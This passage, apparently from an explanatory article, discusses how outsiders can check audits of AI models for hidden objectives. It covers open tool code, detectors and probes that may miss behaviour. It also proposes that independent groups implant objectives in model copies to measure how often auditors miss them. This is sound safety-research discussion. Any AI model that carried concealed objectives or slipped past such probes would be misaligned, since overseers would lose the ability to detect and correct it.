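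Outsiders can now check much of the method behind the Opus 4.6 audit. Fraser-Taliente's team released the tool's training code and trained versions for popular open models, so anyone with enough computing power can measure how often the tool's explanations contain made-up claims, or set up a new auditing game. Shone and Dunlap's detectors also use open models. Kimi K3 has open weights too, but few people can afford to run experiments on a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

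Outsiders can't directly check the findings about closed models, because they can't read Opus 4.6's activations, inspect the mistranslated training examples or measure how often OpenAI's probes miss something. Henry suggests feeding the same inputs to a smaller open model and reading its activations as a proxy. The proxy is weak, because the smaller model may not share the behaviour at all.

A company could give outsiders better evidence without releasing its weights. It could let an independent group implant objectives in copies of its model, have its own auditors search for them, and publish how many the auditors missed.
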